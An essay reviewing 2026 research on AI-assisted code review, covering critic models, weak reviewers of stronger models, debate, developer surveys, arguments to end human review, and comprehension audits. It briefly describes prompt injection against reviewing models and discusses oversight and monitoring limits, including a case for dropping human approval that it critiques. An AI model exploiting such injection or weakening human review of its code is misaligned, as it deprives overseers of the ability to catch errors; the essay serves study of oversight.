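Checks of different kinds overlap much less. In a study of faulty scientific data, Dong compared a critic with a conventional program that checked each item against rules from the data's documentation. The program flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and the critic flagged 65. If their misses were independent, together they would have flagged about 114:

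140 × (1 − 48/140 × 75/140) ≈ 114

They flagged 112. The pattern was even clearer for research reports. A program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers but none of the 25 whose false numbers were the same throughout. The critic flagged 23 of those 25. Dong invented the faults, and real ones may be less neatly divided. Still, a team with one critic would probably gain more from a good set of tests than from a second critic.

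### What a weaker reviewer needs

People will increasingly have to judge code from models that program better than they do. A convenient way to study this is to have a weaker model review a stronger one's code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 154 solutions that GPT-5.4, the stronger model, wrote for real issues in open-source Python projects. The projects' own tests, which neither model saw, showed that 101 of the solutions were defective, and 76 of those lacked something the issue required.

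One issue asked Django, a toolkit for building websites, to reject any value other than `True` or `False` in a certain place. GPT-5.4 added a test and a line that rejects values not in `(True, False)`. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the program still accepted 1. The line looks sensible and is in the right place, and nothing alerts a reviewer to the case it misses.

When the model reviewers saw only the changed code, they tended to approve it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, accepted all nine solutions with omissions in an initial set. Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers an organised but unchecked list of requirements and possible gaps. With this list, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective solutions in that set, but also 86% of the good ones.

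Given the results of the projects' tests, two of the six reviewers classified all 122 remaining solutions correctly. The same tests had determined which solutions counted as correct, so a reviewer only had to repeat the result. Guo and colleagues therefore treat this accuracy as an upper limit. A realistic version replaced the official tests with ones that a model wrote from the issue. It kept a test only if it failed on the old code, which showed that the test checked something the old code lacked. With these tests and an automatic search for errors that the change had introduced, the reviewer rejected 76% of defective solutions and 66% of good ones. A rejection therefore multiplied the odds that a solution was defective by only about 1.15 (0.76/0.66).

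Larger reviewers weren't consistently better, and none of the six was a current leading model. The results suggest that a weak reviewer can do a good job if someone supplies a reliable check on the exact point in doubt, though supplying that check is the hard part. Guo and colleagues call the availability of such a check *groundability*.

### Settling a dispute at one step

A reviewer who can't check a whole program may still be able to check one line of it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei used this idea in 2018 when they proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them.

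Suppose the 700th of the expanded program's 1,024 additions adds 2 instead of 1. One model answers that the program turns 0 into 1,024, and the other answers 1,025. The judge asks both for the value after 512 additions. Both answer 512, so their disagreement must be about the second half. After 768 additions, one answers 768 and the other 769, so it must be about the third quarter. Each question halves the stretch in dispute, and after ten questions a single line is left. The judge reads that line, `x = x + 2`, and decides for the second model without reading the other 1,023 lines.

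Here a computer could run the program. Debate would be more useful for a long argument that a program is correct on every input, which no single run can establish. For debate to work, the argument has to break into steps that the judge can check one at a time, but McAleese and colleagues point out that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to locate. At least one of the models must also detect the other's error and report it. If both misread the manager's sentence in the same way, the debate won't reveal the mistake to the judge. The early experiments on debate give only limited reassurance, because most of them used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories.

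### Developers who already use critics

Most software companies have adopted critics without waiting for answers to these questions. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had personally used AI for code review. Among those who compared their reviews with and without AI, 78% thought it had made the reviews better and 4% worse, while 68% thought it had made them faster and 11% slower.

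Yet developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who didn't. The most likely reason is that people with long queues turn to AI for help. One interviewee had written a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The comparison is also a weak test, because almost everyone at the company had some exposure to AI review, and 93% had seen comments from a review bot. Critics may well have kept the queues from growing longer. But 56% of developers said that keeping up had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and only 22% said it had become easier, so critics had not solved the problem that Chen and Stratton measured across firms.

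Using a critic also takes work. When AI comments appeared on a pull request, 89% of developers checked whether they were valid. Developers most often used AI to understand the change (79%), and only 23% let it post comments automatically. They found it most helpful when the company gave reviewing proper time and support, and when authors had to deal with problems before asking for a review. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through a round of AI review first.

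Developers' own part in reviewing is changing too. In the survey, 71% said they now paid more attention to questions such as design and purpose, though some interviewees had moved to those questions because they no longer had time for the details. 62% said that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author, who may only pass the comments on to an agent. About 9% of the developers invited took part, all from one company, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

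### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people should stop reviewing routine changes. Reviews are supposed to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep the team informed, and Monperrus thinks agents can do each of these more cheaply. An agent can read the whole project and its history, run the tests and fix what it finds, at any hour. Human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and a 2015 paper about Microsoft was titled "Code reviews do not find bugs".

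Monperrus thinks the halfway arrangement, in which agents write the code and people must approve it, combines the worst of both approaches. In this view, requiring approval slows everything down and gives a false sense of safety, because few people can properly examine so much plausible code. The evidence supports much of this. Programmers in Kaufman's study recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions, and the number of approvals without comment rose steeply at the company that He and colleagues studied.

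Monperrus gives weaker support for the claim that agents review well enough than for the claim that people review badly, and the second claim doesn't establish the first. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on review systems from 2022 and 2023 and on benchmark scores for solving issues. To reduce missed defects, Monperrus would have several independent agents review each change and approve it only if they all agree. But in Dong's data, every additional reading brings more false alarms, and the next critic often misses the same defects as the last. Monperrus acknowledges the risk of shared blind spots for security flaws and suggests specialised models, though these may have the same blind spots. Monperrus also concedes that nobody has fully solved *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to the reviewing model in a comment or a name in the code.

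Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a similar end point, which his company is trying to reach. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that his account of how companies adopt AI ends with hundreds or thousands of agents, most of them started by Claude, while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". In July, Cherny said Anthropic was one step away from this.

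The Claude Code team says it aims to minimize human review time without increasing the number of reversed changes or incidents (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and nobody keeps a complete mental model of it (InfoQ, 2026, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*). One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

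InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes a process that has several layers of automated checks and asks for human approval according to risk. For customers, Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* reserves human review for regulated and critical code, but it also recommends that a person responsible for the code approve every merge. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) defends this separation of approving code from reading it. Osmani, who co-wrote the Claude Code team's post, no longer advises people to review every generated line, but still wants every change to have an owner who decides to ship it.

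### Errors that results don't reveal

A team that judges a program by its results finds out about errors when those results look wrong. If the refund program printed negative averages, the shop's manager would complain and an agent would fix it, but a report that showed 75 where the manager wanted 100 would look normal. Repeated use and repair remove the errors that show up in the results people check, so a growing share of the remaining errors don't show up there. People also tend to look harder for a mistake when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them.

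The Claude Code team's goal has the same weakness. Counting reversed changes and incidents captures only the problems somebody has noticed, as it did in He's study.

Bodkin and colleagues worry most about code for AI research. A bug in the scoring of an experiment could make one training method look safer than it is. The program would run, its tests would pass, and researchers would adopt the method. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such a flaw can carry over into a trained model, where it is hard to correct and may be impossible to detect. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think a person's approval means nothing unless they understand what they are approving.

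Reading the code wouldn't catch every such bug, but it can catch some even when the result looks right. A critic model can too, so the argument for human reading applies most strongly to teams that check only results. For a team that also uses good critics, the argument's strength depends on how many bugs a knowledgeable person would find that the critics miss. Newman and colleagues cite studies of public codebases in which human and AI comments complemented each other. That is mildly encouraging, but a comment doesn't necessarily identify a defect.

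### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which examine the people responsible for a piece of work instead of the work. An independent auditor picks and studies a contribution, such as a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to an oral thesis defence. Without help from AI, they must explain the design, how the code behaves and fails, and why they made their choices. For every important point, at least one of them must know the answer. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can do that reliably.

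If they fail, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the contribution until they make up the gap. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. Individuals would face no penalty, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

Auditors would examine only a random sample of contributions, so their chance of finding a failure depends on how common failures are. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Auditors can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they will probably miss a single team that doesn't understand a critical component unless they have a reason to look there.

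No company has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month trial with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's. One aim is to find out whether two auditors would give the same grades. Even a successful trial would not show whether teams that pass write safer code, because people can understand a program well and still overlook a stray `not`.

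They offer data from public code as evidence that understanding is slipping. They examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organisations with AI projects, and compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. By the end, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. For 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, the share of their pull requests that anyone reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout.

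Comments per line have fallen, but reviewers may be putting in about the same effort as before and spreading it over much more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024, and multiplying that by 0.36 or 0.46 gives between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments per contributor. This estimate is rough, because it combines a median with overall rates, but it fits what happened at He's company. Some of the new lines may also need fewer comments, and critics may have dealt with the small points first. Outside the bulk accounts, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a human review, as in early 2024.

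Other data suggest the opposite. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied public pull requests that agents had written and people had merged. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, the share was close to 14%, about the same as for code written by people. They warn that such trends can reverse with reasonable changes in method, such as counting the developer who started the agent as the author instead of a reviewer. Public records can show that somebody clicked on a pull request and commented, but not what that person understood.

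### Low stakes and high stakes

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits for leading AI companies and don't ask every software team to adopt them. Both positions therefore depend on how much harm a missed defect would do.

Suppose a person takes an hour, at a cost of $100, to read a 400-line change that has already passed its tests and an AI review. Suppose also that 2% of such changes still contain a serious defect and that the person would find half of those. Reading then prevents one defect per 100 changes, at a cost of $10,000. (These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with real ones.) For a program that draws a shop's sales charts, a defect might cause an hour of confusion, so Monperrus is right that reading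 every line wastes money. For a program that moves customers' money, one defect could cost millions, so reading is worth the money even if the person finds only one defect in ten. Monperrus's claim that the costs of human review now exceed its benefits doesn't account for how much the cost of a defect varies among programs between these two extremes, where most of the disagreement lies.

Whether anyone would notice a failure matters as well as how much harm it would do. A website outage is expensive, but everyone notices and the team can restore the old version within minutes, so steering by exception can work there. An error in the refund report would do little harm, but nobody would notice it. Software that doses medicine, or that measures whether an AI model is safe to release, can do serious harm without anyone noticing. The argument for human understanding is strongest for programs like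 these. Human reading alone is too unreliable for them, so they also need independent tests and, where someone can state precisely what the program must do, a proof.

Somebody also has to decide which changes are high-risk. Monperrus would let agents call in a person when they are uncertain or when a change crosses a set threshold. But an agent that misses a defect usually has no reason to report uncertainty, and in Dong's experiment, 57 of the 110 defective functions went unflagged in all twenty readings. A fixed rule, such as requiring a human reader for anything that touches payments, doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, but it can become outdated. If the shop began using the refund program's averages to decide which customers may buy on credit, the program's errors would start to harm customers even though its code hadn't changed.
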